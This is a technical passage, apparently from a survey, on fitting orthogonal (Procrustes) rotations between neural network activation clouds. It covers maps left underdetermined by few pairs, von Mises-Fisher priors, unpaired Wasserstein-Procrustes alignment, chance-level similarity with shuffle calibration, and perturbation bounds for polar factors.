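The same sums and differences determine the size of the error in a rotation fitted to noisy data. Levinson and colleagues found them in the denominators of the solution's derivatives. When det M is zero, the pure rotation is still stable as long as s_{d−1} is positive. In the first example, at diag(1, 0), only the unconstrained solution jumps, so Levinson and colleagues are too broad in describing the pure rotation as discontinuous wherever det M is zero.

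*Deep Regression on Manifolds* (2021) states that the best pure rotation is unique if and only if det M is positive or the last two singular values of M differ, which matches the table. *Equivariant Latent Alignment via Flow Matching under Group Symmetries* requires only that M have rank two or more in three dimensions. This is not enough, because diag(2, 1, −1) has rank three, yet every rotation about the first axis fits it equally well.

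For activation clouds, ruling out reflections removes the jump but rarely makes the whole map stable. With fewer pairs than dimensions, s_{d−1} is usually zero along with s_d, so neither the best orthogonal map nor the best rotation is unique.

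## Which parts of the map do the data determine?

With fewer pairs than dimensions, many orthogonal maps fit the pairs equally well. They all agree on the directions that the fitted activations span, but on the remaining directions they can differ in any way that keeps the map orthogonal. Anyone who fits a map therefore also chooses, knowingly or not, what it does on those directions.

### The family of equally good maps

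Suppose that some orthogonal map R₀ carries X exactly onto Y, and that the rows of X span r of the d dimensions. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, works out which other orthogonal maps fit just as well. With activations as rows, the argument runs as follows:

1. If R also fits, then XR = XR₀. Multiplying both sides by R₀ᵀ gives XZ = X, where Z = RR₀ᵀ is orthogonal.
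2. Z therefore leaves every row of X in place, and with them every vector in their span.
3. Z preserves angles, so it sends vectors perpendicular to the span to vectors that are also perpendicular to it. Within those d − r dimensions Z can be any orthogonal map, because X has no component there.

The maps that fit are therefore all the products ZR₀, and an orthogonal map on d − r dimensions has (d − r)(d − r − 1)/2 free parameters. When r = d − 1, there are no free parameters, and the only remaining choice is whether to reflect the last direction. Ruling out reflections removes this choice, as in the satellite problem.

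Real clouds never match exactly, but the best maps still form a family of this kind. Let U_r and V_r hold the singular vectors of M with non-zero singular values, and U₀ and V₀ the rest. *Fair Fact-Checking* proves that the best maps are exactly

R = U_r V_rᵀ + U₀ W V₀ᵀ,

where W is any orthogonal matrix of size d − r, and r is now the rank of M. The trace that the best map maximises is a sum of zᵢᵢsᵢ, and it reaches its maximum only if zᵢᵢ = 1 wherever sᵢ is positive. Rows and columns of Z have length one, so all other entries in those rows and columns must be zero. That leaves a free orthogonal block for the zero singular values.

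With 100 centred pairs in 4,096 dimensions, r is at most 99. The pairs then fix at most 400,554 of the 8,386,560 parameters of an orthogonal map and leave at least 7,986,006 free. The first direction fixes 4,095 parameters, and each further direction fixes one fewer than the last. With 750 pairs, about 5.6 million parameters are still free. A fixed parameter has a unique best-fit value, but noise can still make that value wrong.

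Pairs relate two coordinate systems without making either the true one. Li notes that if network A shares inputs with B, and B shares other inputs with C, multiplying the two fitted maps aligns A with C. The alignment is complete only if the pairs used to fit each map span all the dimensions.

### What happens to a new activation

After centring, we can split a new activation x into a part inside the span of U_r and a part x_out perpendicular to it. Every map in the family sends the inside part to the same place. x_out keeps its length and lands somewhere perpendicular to V_r, but the pairs carry no information about its direction there.

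This matters more when more of x lies outside the span of the centred pairs. An activation pointing in a random direction would have only 99/4,096, or 2.4%, of its squared length inside the span of 100 centred pairs. Real activations concentrate in far fewer directions. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, the span of 750 pairs contained over 98% of the squared length of new activations, so the choice of completion hardly affected the results.

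A small example shows how the choices differ. Suppose there are two centred pairs. The first maps (1, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.87, 0), a 60-degree turn in the plane of the first two axes, and the second maps (−1, 0, 0) to (−0.5, −0.87, 0). Here r = 1. The new activation (1, 1, 1) has length 1.73, and its outside part is (0, 1, 1).

| How the map treats the undetermined directions | Where (1, 1, 1) goes | Length |
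|---|---|---|
| Whatever the decomposition routine returns | (0.5, 0.87, 0) plus a vector of length 1.41 in an arbitrary perpendicular direction | 1.73 |
| Send them to zero | (0.5, 0.87, 0) | 1.00 |
| Leave them unrotated | (0.5, 1.87, 1) | 2.18 |
| Choose the best map closest to the identity | (−0.37, 1.37, 1) | 1.73 |
| Add a prior with F = I and k = 0.1 (explained below) | (−0.25, 1.39, 1) | 1.73 |

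A singular value decomposition routine applied to a d-by-d matrix M returns d columns each for U and V. If M has rank below d, the routine fills the remaining columns with arbitrary perpendicular directions. The product UVᵀ then sends each filler column of U to the filler column of V in the same position, although the data don't relate the two. The routine gives no warning. The thin decomposition doesn't help if the clouds have equal widths, because M is then square and the thin and full versions are the same. One has to drop the columns with zero singular values explicitly.

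*Fair Fact-Checking* measured how arbitrary the returned map is. For Llama-3B, which has 3,072 dimensions, the routine's maps were on average 76.5 from the identity in Frobenius distance, close to the 78.4 typical of a random rotation. Other maps that fit the same pairs equally well came within 38.7 of the identity. Across two models, more than a third of the 42 returned maps included a reflection.

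**Sending the directions to zero.** Dropping those columns gives the partial isometry U_r V_rᵀ. A ridge map also sends any vector perpendicular to the rows of X to zero, whatever the penalty, because its solution can be written as Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y. Since the last step of the procedure adds mean_Y back, a point that differs from the source cloud's average only along the missing directions is mapped to the target cloud's average.

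Sending x_out to zero is often the safer prediction. If the true map is orthogonal and there is no noise, it gives a squared error of ‖x_out‖². An orthogonal completion that puts x_out at an angle θ from its true image gives 2‖x_out‖²(1 − cos θ), which is smaller only if θ is below 60 degrees. A random orthogonal completion gives 2‖x_out‖² on average.

*Fair Fact-Checking* argues for an orthogonal completion because it is invertible and so deletes nothing, whereas a ridge map can destroy information. This is true, and a new probe trained on the mapped activations could use the preserved information. But the later layers of the target model are not retrained, and they would receive the outside part along the wrong directions.

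**Leaving the perpendicular directions unrotated.** Rotating the span of X and leaving everything perpendicular to it fixed gives an orthogonal map only if the two clouds span the same subspace. In the example they don't. The map sends (1, 0, 0) most of the way towards (0, 1, 0) but leaves (0, 1, 0) fixed, so it is not orthogonal, and the length of the new activation grows from 1.73 to 2.18. In an illustration in *Fair Fact-Checking*, both clouds lie in the same plane and the third axis stays fixed, but two real clouds with few pairs would rarely span the same subspace.

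**The best map closest to the identity.** One can pick the orthogonal map in the family that is closest to I, which turns the undetermined directions as little as possible. Since ‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R), this means maximising the trace of R. Only the term U₀WV₀ᵀ depends on W, so the best W is itself a Procrustes solution, the polar factor of U₀ᵀV₀. It is unique if that matrix is invertible. In the example, the resulting map rotates the plane of the first two axes by 60 degrees and leaves the third axis fixed.

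Fitting a cloud to itself is a good test of an implementation. This choice returns the identity exactly, while the routine's own choice is guaranteed to match the identity only on the directions that the cloud spans.

Choosing the completion closest to the identity makes sense if both clouds come from the same layer of the same model, for instance with inputs in two languages, because coordinate 7 is then the same neuron or channel in both. Between separately trained networks, coordinate 7 of one has no particular relation to coordinate 7 of the other, so the identity is an arbitrary target and this completion is no better than a random one.

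### A prior on the rotation

Andreella and Finos make the choice explicit by giving every orthogonal map a probability before seeing the pairs. Their ProMises model uses the von Mises-Fisher distribution, whose density is proportional to

exp(k tr(FᵀR)).

The d-by-d matrix F encodes which maps are plausible, and k ≥ 0 sets how strongly the distribution favours them. At k = 0 all orthogonal maps are equally likely, and as k grows the probability concentrates on the polar factor of F.

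This prior fits the Procrustes problem neatly. If the noise is Gaussian with variance ν² in every coordinate, the logarithm of the probability of Y given X and R is tr(RᵀM)/ν² plus terms that do not depend on R. Adding the logarithm of the prior gives tr(Rᵀ(M/ν² + kF)). The most probable map is therefore the polar factor of M/ν² + kF, or, with ν² = 1, of

M + kF.

One adds kF to the cross-covariance matrix and decomposes the sum as before. Noisier data automatically give the prior more weight.

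Andreella and Finos state that the solution is unique whenever F has full rank. The exact condition is that M + kF has full rank, which a full-rank F doesn't guarantee. With M = diag(−1, 0), F = I and k = 1, the sum is diag(0, 1), so the solution is determined only up to a reflection. Such cases are rare. The determinant of M + kF is a polynomial in k of degree d whose leading coefficient, det F, is nonzero, so it can be zero for at most d values of k.

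With F = I, the prior pulls the map towards the identity, which fills in the directions that the pairs leave undetermined. As k shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches the best-fitting map that is closest to the identity, which may still be a reflection. At any larger k, the prior also biases the map in the directions that the pairs determine. In the example, the turn falls from 60 degrees to 55 at k = 0.1 and to 30 at k = 1.

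Other choices of F can encode more specific knowledge. For brain scans, Andreella and Finos let each entry of F decrease exponentially with the distance between two voxels, which favours maps that mix neighbouring voxels. Choosing F is much harder for two separately trained networks.

Andreella and Finos's reduced version for very wide clouds loses part of this benefit. It replaces F with a small n-by-n matrix, Q_XᵀFQ_Y, and the map it returns still sends everything outside the span to zero, so the prior acts only inside the span. They state that the reduced problem reaches the same maximum as the full one. That cannot be true when F = I, because for large k the full maximum grows like kd and the reduced one grows at most like kn.

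### What unpaired clouds reveal

Activations from inputs with no known partners are usually much easier to collect than pairs, but whether they help depends on the shape of the clouds. Suppose first that both clouds are whitened, so each has mean zero and identity covariance. Rotating a whitened cloud by R leaves its covariance unchanged, because RᵀIR = I. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, conclude that the means and covariances of unpaired whitened clouds contain no information about the rotation between them.

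The main result of that paper concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), networks that learn to give related inputs similar activations. It gives conditions under which JEPAs trained separately on images and on text learn the same representation up to a rotation. Li disputes how far the theorem applies, but in both papers d pairs in general position identify the rotation when there is no noise. If the means also have to be estimated, d + 1 pairs are needed.

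Clouds that are not whitened constrain the map further. If Y has the same distribution as X after a rotation R, R must carry each principal direction of X to the direction of Y with the same variance. When all the variances differ, only the sign of each direction remains undetermined, which leaves 2^d candidate maps instead of a continuous family. Skewness can determine the signs, since when a cloud has a longer tail on one side of a direction, only one sign lines up the tails. In practice, many directions have nearly equal variances, and estimates from a finite sample mix them up.

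For whitened clouds, only higher-order structure can identify the rotation. A whitened Gaussian distribution has no such structure and looks the same after any rotation. Balestriero and LeCun point out that a finite set of points in two or more dimensions can never be that symmetric, so its shape can reveal the rotation. Li lists a more specific method for activations that are mixtures of independent, non-Gaussian components. Independent component analysis, which separates such mixtures, can recover the components up to order and sign, and the shapes of their distributions can then be used to match them across networks. In Li's simulations, the matching was perfect when the shapes differed and at chance level when they were the same. Li adds that it is hard to check whether real activations are such mixtures.

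The shape of the clouds can also fail to determine the map. A square looks the same after a quarter-turn and after certain reflections, so if the pairing of the corners is unknown, eight orthogonal maps fit one copy of a square perfectly onto another. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, prove more generally that for methods that match points by their pairwise distances, any relabelling that preserves all the distances fits as well as the true matching, whatever the sample size or optimiser.

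The test case was nine evenly spaced hues, which form a ring in a standard colour space. Raising the number of restarts from 5 to 320 hardly improved the matching on such a ring, while nine irregularly placed points were matched correctly at every number of restarts. A second test split the units of 93 layers and other representations from 12 vision models into halves and matched one half to the other. The matching was badly wrong in 75% of cases with the nine hues and in 2% with nine colours chosen to avoid the symmetry. None of the models' clouds was exactly symmetric, so near-symmetry is enough to cause these errors.

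### Matching and rotating in turn

The standard method for unpaired clouds is Wasserstein-Procrustes, from Grave, Joulin and Berthet (2018), in *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes*. It looks for an orthogonal map R and a reordering P of the rows of Y that together minimise ‖XR − PY‖². Each is easy to find if the other is known, so the basic scheme alternates:

1. Keep R fixed and match every point of XR with one point of Y so that the summed squared distance is as small as possible. The square root of this smallest sum is, up to scaling, the Wasserstein distance between the clouds.
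2. Keep the matching fixed and compute the Procrustes solution from XᵀPY.

Neither step can increase the error, but the process often settles on a wrong matching. Exact matching also takes on the order of n³ operations. Grave and colleagues therefore match small random batches. After each batch, they move R a little towards the batch's solution and replace the result with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

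The result depends heavily on the starting point. Grave and colleagues find one by comparing the dot products within each cloud, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which stay the same under any rotation. Finding the reordering that best matches these two matrices is intractable in general, so they allow fractional matchings, which makes the problem convex. In a test on two sets of word embeddings from different training algorithms, the method matched 59% of words correctly from a random start and 98.5% from this starting point.

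Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, use a coarser start to align image models with language models. They group each cloud into 30 clusters, match the cluster centres by their geometry, and average over 30 repetitions before alternating between matching and rotating. Over 21 combinations of models, an average of 15% of candidates lay closer to an item than its true partner did, compared with 50% by chance and 0.06% for a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. The map therefore gets broad categories right but seldom the exact partner.

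The result also depends on the networks. Balestriero and LeCun ran the same method with a text model trained to produce similar activations for different descriptions of the same image, and the figure fell to 1.8%. With a model trained on the same texts to predict the next word, the figure averaged 29%, and half of the runs failed.

Unpaired data can also supplement a few true pairs. Schnaus and colleagues compute one cross-covariance from the true pairs and another from the guessed pairs, scale up the first to count about as much as the second, and take the polar factor of their sum. The sum has the same form as M + kF, with the guessed pairs as the prior. With 100 true pairs or fewer, their method clearly outperformed earlier ones.

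## How much of a good fit is due to chance?

The Procrustes solution is the orthogonal map that best fits the given pairs, so it fits accidental matches as well as real ones. Two unrelated clouds therefore still have a positive shape similarity, which can be close to 1 when there are few pairs.

### Few points in many dimensions

Take two clouds of n points in d dimensions, and draw every coordinate independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance one. Nothing links the i-th point of one cloud to the i-th point of the other. If d is much larger than n, a rotation still fits them almost perfectly:

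1. A point's squared length is a sum of d squared coordinates, each 1 on average, so every point has a length close to √d.
2. The dot product of two different points is a sum of d terms that average zero, so its typical size is √d. The cosine of the angle between them is then about 1/√d, which is 0.016 at d = 4,096, so the points are nearly perpendicular.
3. Each cloud is therefore a set of n nearly perpendicular arrows of equal length. An orthogonal map can carry any such set onto any other, in any order.

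M has n nonzero singular values, all close to d. They sum to about nd, and ‖X‖‖Y‖ is also about nd, so the shape similarity tends to 1. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) proves more generally that if the dot products within one cloud nearly equal those within the other, some orthogonal map brings the clouds close together. Its bound is too loose to give a useful number here. Random matrix theory gives a chance level of about 1 − n/(4d) for large Gaussian clouds with n ≤ d, which is 0.97 for 500 pairs in 4,096 dimensions.

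### Many points per dimension

More pairs lower the chance level, but slowly. Suppose that n is now much larger than d:

1. Each entry of M is a sum of n products of unrelated numbers, so it behaves like a Gaussian number with mean zero and variance n.
2. The singular values of a large d-by-d matrix of such numbers lie between 0 and 2√(nd), and their histogram has the shape of a quarter circle. The mean of a quarter-circle distribution of radius r is 4r/(3π), so the average singular value is 8/(3π) × √(nd), or about 0.85√(nd).
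3. There are d singular values, so they sum to 0.85 d√(nd). Dividing by ‖X‖‖Y‖ ≈ nd gives a shape similarity of about 0.85√(d/n).

| Pairs per dimension, n/d | Pairs at d = 4,096 | Shape similarity of unrelated clouds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 512 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16,384 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 40,960 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 409,600 | 0.085 |

Getting the chance level below 0.1 takes about 72 pairs per dimension, which is 295,000 pairs at d = 4,096.

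Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which usually lowers the chance level. If both clouds spread evenly over only k directions, k replaces d in the formula. For example, 500 unrelated pairs score about 0.38 when k = 100, instead of 0.97. Real clouds don't have a sharp cut-off, so measuring the chance level is safer than calculating it.

### The bias of shape distance

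The same effect distorts comparisons between related networks. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) defines the true squared distance between two networks as the misfit per input after the best rotation, averaged over all the inputs the networks could receive. Researchers normally estimate it by computing the misfit on the n inputs they have. This plug-in estimate is too low on average because the rotation partly fits chance features of the sample. For the same reason, the plug-in estimate of shape similarity is too high when the true similarity is low.

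Pospisil and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case error, assuming that no activation vector is longer than B√d for some constant B. They divide the error in the squared distance by d so that it doesn't grow merely because the vectors get longer.

The upper bound scales roughly as d/√n, so halving the guaranteed error, or keeping it constant when d doubles, takes about four times as many inputs. The guarantee is weak in practice because the squared distance divided by d always lies between 0 and 2B², while the main term of the bound is 2B²d√(ln 2d)/√n. The bound is uninformative until n exceeds d² ln(2d), which is about 53,000 inputs at d = 100.

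The lower bound comes from an example much like the one above, with coordinates of +B or −B chosen by coin flips. When n is much larger than d and both are large, the error is (16B²/3π)√(d/n). The true value is 2B², so the estimate is too low by a fraction 0.85√(d/n), which equals the chance similarity. In this example, n only has to double when d doubles to keep the error the same.

Both bounds give a worst-case error that falls as 1/√n, but they differ by a factor of about √d. Part of the gap probably comes from the proof of the upper bound, which bounds the largest singular value of the sampling error as if all the activity lay along one direction, then multiplies by d as if every singular value were that large.

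Pospisil and colleagues also show that the error varies little from sample to sample. Two researchers who each draw 500 inputs would get similar answers, both wrong in the same direction, so agreement between repeated runs is not evidence that the answer is accurate.

### Trading bias for variance

The hard quantity to estimate is the sum of the singular values of the true cross-covariance matrix, the matrix that M/n approaches as n grows. Call it C. Pospisil and colleagues estimate this sum from quantities that are easier to handle:

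1. The squared singular values of C are the eigenvalues of CCᵀ. The sum of their p-th powers, for p = 1, 2 and so on, has an unbiased estimator. For p = 1 it is the average, over all pairs of different inputs, of their dot product in the first network times their dot product in the second. Leaving out the products of an input with itself is what removes the bias.
2. The singular values are the square roots of those eigenvalues, and a polynomial can approximate the square root. The same polynomial, applied to the estimated power sums, gives an estimate of the sum of singular values.
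3. An optimiser chooses the polynomial's coefficients to minimise the worst possible squared bias plus the variance, which it estimates by resampling the inputs. The user can cap the bias.

With a tighter cap on the bias, the polynomial must follow the square root more closely. This takes higher powers, which are much noisier to estimate. Some bias is unavoidable, because the squared Procrustes distance has no unbiased estimator, as Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance*.

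In simulations, the moment estimator, which uses power sums (moments), was accurate over the whole range of true similarities, while the plug-in estimator was far too high when the true similarity was low. The moment estimator's results varied more between runs, however, and this variation grew with d. The method also gives confidence intervals that allow for the remaining bias, and the 95% intervals missed the true value in only 2.3% of the simulations.

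Real neural recordings were harder. Pospisil and colleagues used seven recordings from the visual cortex of mice that saw about 2,800 natural images twice each. They kept the 80 neurons with the clearest signal in each recording and compared groups of 40.

- Two groups of neurons that saw different images have a true similarity of 0. With 400 images, the moment estimator correctly gave about 0 and the plug-in estimator was too high.
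- One group compared with itself on a repeat of the same images has a true similarity of 1. Here the moment estimator was too low and did worse than the plug-in estimator, and its confidence intervals covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.
- For two different groups that saw the same images, the moment estimate was near 0.5, but with 400 images the interval again covered almost everything. Using all the images narrowed it to roughly 0.25 to 0.75.

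They also compared 100 neurons from each of two ResNet-50 image classifiers, treating the similarity over 432,064 images as the true value. On small samples the plug-in estimate was up to three times too high, while the moment estimate was close. The plug-in bias was smaller for sets of neurons whose activity spread over more directions (a correlation of −0.31). The formula for unrelated clouds suggests the opposite, so it predicts the bias poorly when the networks are related.

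### Scoring on held-out pairs

The simplest safeguard against chance agreement is to fit the rotation on one set of pairs and score it on another. If the clouds are unrelated, the shape similarity on the held-out pairs is zero on average, provided it is computed with the fitted rotation and not the best rotation for those pairs.

Unlike the fitted score, the held-out score is slightly too low, because a rotation fitted to a finite sample is not quite the best one for the whole population. The true value therefore lies, on average, between the fitted and held-out scores. Suppose that after the true rotation, each coordinate of one Gaussian cloud correlates at 0.5 with its partner in the other, so the true shape similarity is 0.5. With ten pairs per dimension, the fitted score is about 0.54 and the held-out score about 0.46.

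*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) ran a similar test with 64 dimensions and 50,000 fitting pairs, enough for the two scores to nearly coincide. On separate test points, the rotation recovered the preset correlation with an average error of −0.004, while a full linear map overshot it by 0.063. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the overshoot with so many pairs. A full linear map can stretch the directions that match best, which raises the score.

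Another common held-out score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the target's mean. A rotation between unrelated clouds of equal total variance has an R² of about −1, because it cannot shrink its predictions as a ridge map can. An R² near 0 can therefore be chance level for a ridge map, but it is above chance for a rotation.

Held-out scoring fails to detect a chance fit when the test set contains near-copies of the fitting inputs. Suppose two networks are unrelated except that each gives nearly the same activation to a sentence and its paraphrase. If 500 sentences go into the fitting set and their paraphrases into the test set, the rotation fits the sentences by chance with a similarity of up to 0.97. Each paraphrase lies very close to its sentence in both clouds, so the test score is about as high. Neighbouring words from one document or frames from one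 video cause the same problem. Splitting by document, video or template avoids it by keeping related inputs in the same set.

Choosing the layer or the number of directions by the test score also inflates that score. That choice needs a third set of pairs.

### Refitting on shuffled pairs

Shuffling the rows of Y destroys the pairing but leaves the shape of each cloud unchanged. One must then fit a new rotation and compute the same score, because reusing the original rotation would leave out the freedom to fit chance patterns. Unlike the formulas above, a shuffle automatically accounts for the real clouds' uneven variances.

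The shuffled score belongs next to the real one, since a shape similarity of 0.60 means little if shuffled pairs reach 0.55. It can also show that a score partly reflects something other than the pairing. *Two Stages of Folding* (2026), which aligned the internal representations of protein-folding models, shuffled the pairs before fitting and then measured R² on test data. Ridge maps still reached about 0.1 to 0.25, which the paper attributes to the maps fitting properties of each cloud separately rather than the pairing. The Procrustes maps scored below zero, and after whitening they scored about −1, close to the score of a random rotation.

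An ordinary shuffle doesn't reveal the paraphrase problem. It gives each fitting sentence a wrong partner, so the refitted rotation scores about zero on correctly paired paraphrases, and the unshuffled score of 0.97 looks like strong evidence of a real match. To reveal the problem, one has to shuffle in groups before splitting the data, moving each sentence together with its paraphrase. The leak then raises the shuffled score to near 0.97 too.

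### Calibrating for width and depth

Wider networks get higher chance scores from the same number of inputs, so raw scores can make large models look more alike than small ones. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn the shuffle into a correction that works for any similarity score:

1. Compute the real score and the scores of, say, 200 shuffles.
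2. Sort all 201 scores and take the 191st as the threshold τ. If the clouds are unrelated, the real score exceeds τ at most 5% of the time.
3. Report (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if that is negative. A perfect match still scores 1.

Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. The maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical one, so this practice favours deeper models, which have more layer pairs to compare. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply each shuffle to all layers at once, take the maximum over layer pairs, and compare the real maximum with the maxima from the shuffles.

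They used the method to retest the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that networks converge on the same representation of the world as they improve, even if some learn from images and others from text. In the original setting, with 1,024 image-caption pairs, the raw Procrustes similarity between vision and language models had a correlation of 0.89 with the language model's capability, which fell to 0.39 after calibration. This test covered only 48 model pairs, because each shuffle needs a new singular value decomposition. For centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the dot products within each cloud and fits no rotation, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on 204 pairs. For the overlap between each input's nearest neighbours in the two models, it only fell from 0.85 to 0.84.

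Chance accounts for much of the apparent trend with scale in the CKA and Procrustes scores, but all 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than expected by chance.

A calibrated score is not an estimate of the true similarity, because the bias in the fitted score is largest for unrelated clouds and the correction therefore removes too much from related ones. In the example with a true similarity of 0.5 and ten pairs per dimension, the fitted score is 0.54 and the threshold about 0.27, so the calibrated score is 0.27/0.73, or about 0.37. Xiong and colleagues object more generally that an empirical zero point doesn't remove the bias from sampling few inputs or few neurons.

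Scores based on squared singular values, such as CKA, are easier to correct because they need no square root. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) notes that REEF, a method for checking whether one language model derives from another, computes CKA from 200 inputs. When there are far more dimensions than inputs, unrelated random clouds get a high CKA. Leaving out the comparisons of each input with itself largely removes this effect. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), a version of CKA that does this gave at most 0.00054 on shuffled pairs from real networks.

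Correcting only for the number of inputs can make the measured similarity too low when the neurons are also a small sample, as in brain recordings. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that CKA corrected in this way can be close to zero for perfectly aligned representations. Xiong and colleagues' centred kernel distance has an unbiased estimator that accounts for the sampling of both inputs and neurons, but it measures how different two clouds are and doesn't provide a rotation between them.

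### Better than chance, but matched to what?

A score well above the shuffled one shows that the pairing carries information, but that information may be coarse. In *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) replaced every caption in a photograph collection with that of a similar image. Two annotators agreed that the new caption was wrong for an estimated 61% of the images. CKA was still 0.66, compared with 0.46 when 80% of the images kept their captions and the rest got random ones. Across 22 models that match images with text, the re-pairing with similar images' captions cut the share of images whose assigned caption ranked first to about a tenth of its original value.

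Weng and colleagues did not fit rotations, but the same probably applies to their results, since broad differences between kinds of scene usually account for most of a cloud's variance. Shuffling only among similar inputs is a stricter control. If the score barely drops, the rotation has matched categories rather than individual inputs.

A shuffle also does not show that the match results from training. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared the language models Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 with untrained, randomly initialised models. At the middle layers, both CKA and the Procrustes measure gave higher alignment for the untrained models than for the trained ones, probably because untrained networks receive the same inputs and preserve some of the similarities between them. Shuffling destroys this real pairing even though neither network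 has learned anything, so a comparison with untrained copies of the same models is needed to detect the effect.

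## How large is the error of a fitted rotation?

To measure the error of a fitted rotation, we need a case with a known right answer. Suppose that Y = XR + N, where R is the true orthogonal map and N is an n-by-d matrix of independent noise with mean zero and variance ν² in every entry. The cross-covariance matrix is then

M = XᵀY = XᵀXR + XᵀN.

If X has full rank, the polar factor of M would be exactly R without the noise term. The error of the fitted map therefore depends on how much a polar factor changes when its matrix changes a little.

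### How a small change in M turns the map

Let M = U S Vᵀ now stand for the noise-free matrix, with polar factor R = UVᵀ, and add a small matrix E to M.

1. Write the new polar factor as U(I + W)Vᵀ, with W small. This matrix must be orthogonal, so (I + W)ᵀ(I + W) = I. If we ignore products of small quantities, this means that Wᵀ = −W.
2. Express the change in the same coordinates, as F = UᵀEV. Then M + E = U(S + F)Vᵀ.
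3. The transpose of a Procrustes solution times its matrix is always symmetric. Here that product is V(I + W)ᵀ(S + F)Vᵀ, so S + F − WS must be symmetric to first order.
4. Setting it equal to its transpose gives SW + WS = F − Fᵀ. In entry (i, j), the left side is (sᵢ + sⱼ)Wᵢⱼ.

The map therefore changes by UWVᵀ, with

Wᵢⱼ = (Fᵢⱼ − Fⱼᵢ) / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

The earlier worked example with three inputs provides a check on the formula. The true map was a rotation of 90 degrees, and the fitted one was about 87 degrees. F₁₂ and F₂₁ differ by 0.5, and the two singular values of XᵀXR sum to 10, so the formula gives an error of 0.5/10 = 0.05 radians, or 2.9 degrees, which matches the difference between the two rotations.

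To first order, only the difference between Fᵢⱼ and Fⱼᵢ affects the fitted rotation, so a change in M with a symmetric F has no effect at that order. Only d(d − 1)/2 of the d² independent ways to change M affect the rotation to first order.

The denominators are sums of singular values, not gaps between them, although gaps do matter for the singular vectors taken separately. If s₁ and s₂ are nearly equal, a tiny change in M can rotate the first two columns of U by a large angle, but the first two columns of V rotate by the same amount and the two rotations cancel in UVᵀ. Many nearly equal variances in a cloud are therefore no problem for the Procrustes method, as long as the variances are not small.

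Choy (2026) derives the same denominators for 3-by-3 matrices in *Training Without Orthogonalization, Inference With SVD*, a study of neural networks that output rotations, but wrongly concludes that the map jumps when two singular values cross. Levinson and colleagues proved that the polar factor changes smoothly wherever det M is not zero, including at such crossings.

Choy also makes a sign error when solving for the changes in U and V. This doesn't affect the size of the fitted rotation's error when det M is positive. When det M is negative and only pure rotations are allowed, it turns the correct denominators sᵢ − s_d into sᵢ + s_d. Choy therefore misses the instability seen in the earlier two-by-two examples.

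### Worst-case bounds

By the formula, if E has Frobenius norm 1 and only turns the plane of the i-th and j-th singular directions, the map moves by 2/(sᵢ + sⱼ). The largest movement for any E of this size is 2/(s_{d−1} + s_d), which occurs when E turns the plane of the last two directions.

A first-order formula gives no guarantee for a change of a definite size. Ren-Cang Li proved one in 1995, which *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ⁴-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group* (2019) restates. If M and M + E are both invertible, with smallest singular values s_d and s′_d, then their polar factors R and R′ satisfy

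‖R′ − R‖ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (s_d + s′_d).

The bound holds in the Frobenius norm, the operator norm, and every other norm that orthogonal maps leave unchanged. It is slightly pessimistic for small changes, because it uses the smallest singular value twice where the first-order formula has s_{d−1} + s_d.

With fewer pairs than dimensions, M is not invertible and the theorem doesn't apply. Li and Sun (2002) instead bounded the change in the partial isometry U_r V_rᵀ, which sends the undetermined directions to zero. If M and M + E have the same rank r, the partial isometry changes by at most 2‖E‖/(s_r + s′_r) in the Frobenius norm.

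Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Sharp Frobenius-Norm Perturbation Bounds for Subunitary and Positive Polar Factors*, sharpened this bound by using all the singular values. The gain disappears when the singular values barely change, as happens with small noise. They also found a 3-by-3 example of rank two where the bound fails in the operator norm. The partial isometry moves by 0.72, while the bound would allow only 0.69.

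Xu and Zhang show that if the rank changes, the two partial isometries differ by at least the square root of the difference in rank, even when E is tiny. They also cite a bound by Chen and Li for this case, which divides ‖E‖ by the smallest nonzero singular value of either matrix. That singular value is at most ‖E‖ when the rank changes, so the bound is never below 1. When there are few pairs, adding another usually raises the rank of M by one, which moves the partial isometry by at least 1, however small the new activations are.

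These bounds allow E to be any matrix, but noise in Y always enters as XᵀN. Söderkvist used this structure to get a sharper bound for pure rotations. Let l₁ ≥ … ≥ l_d be the eigenvalues of XᵀX, which are n times the variances of the centred cloud along its principal directions. If the two clouds fit exactly and one then changes Y by a matrix of norm ε, the rotation moves by at most about

√2 ε / √(l_{d−1} + l_d).

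Computing M first and then applying the polar-factor bound gives an error bound that is larger by a factor of roughly √(l₁ / (l_{d−1} + l_d)). This makes it much looser for activation clouds, whose variances differ by orders of magnitude. The bound is loose because it allows for large changes in the rows of M that belong to weak directions, where the noise term XᵀN is small.

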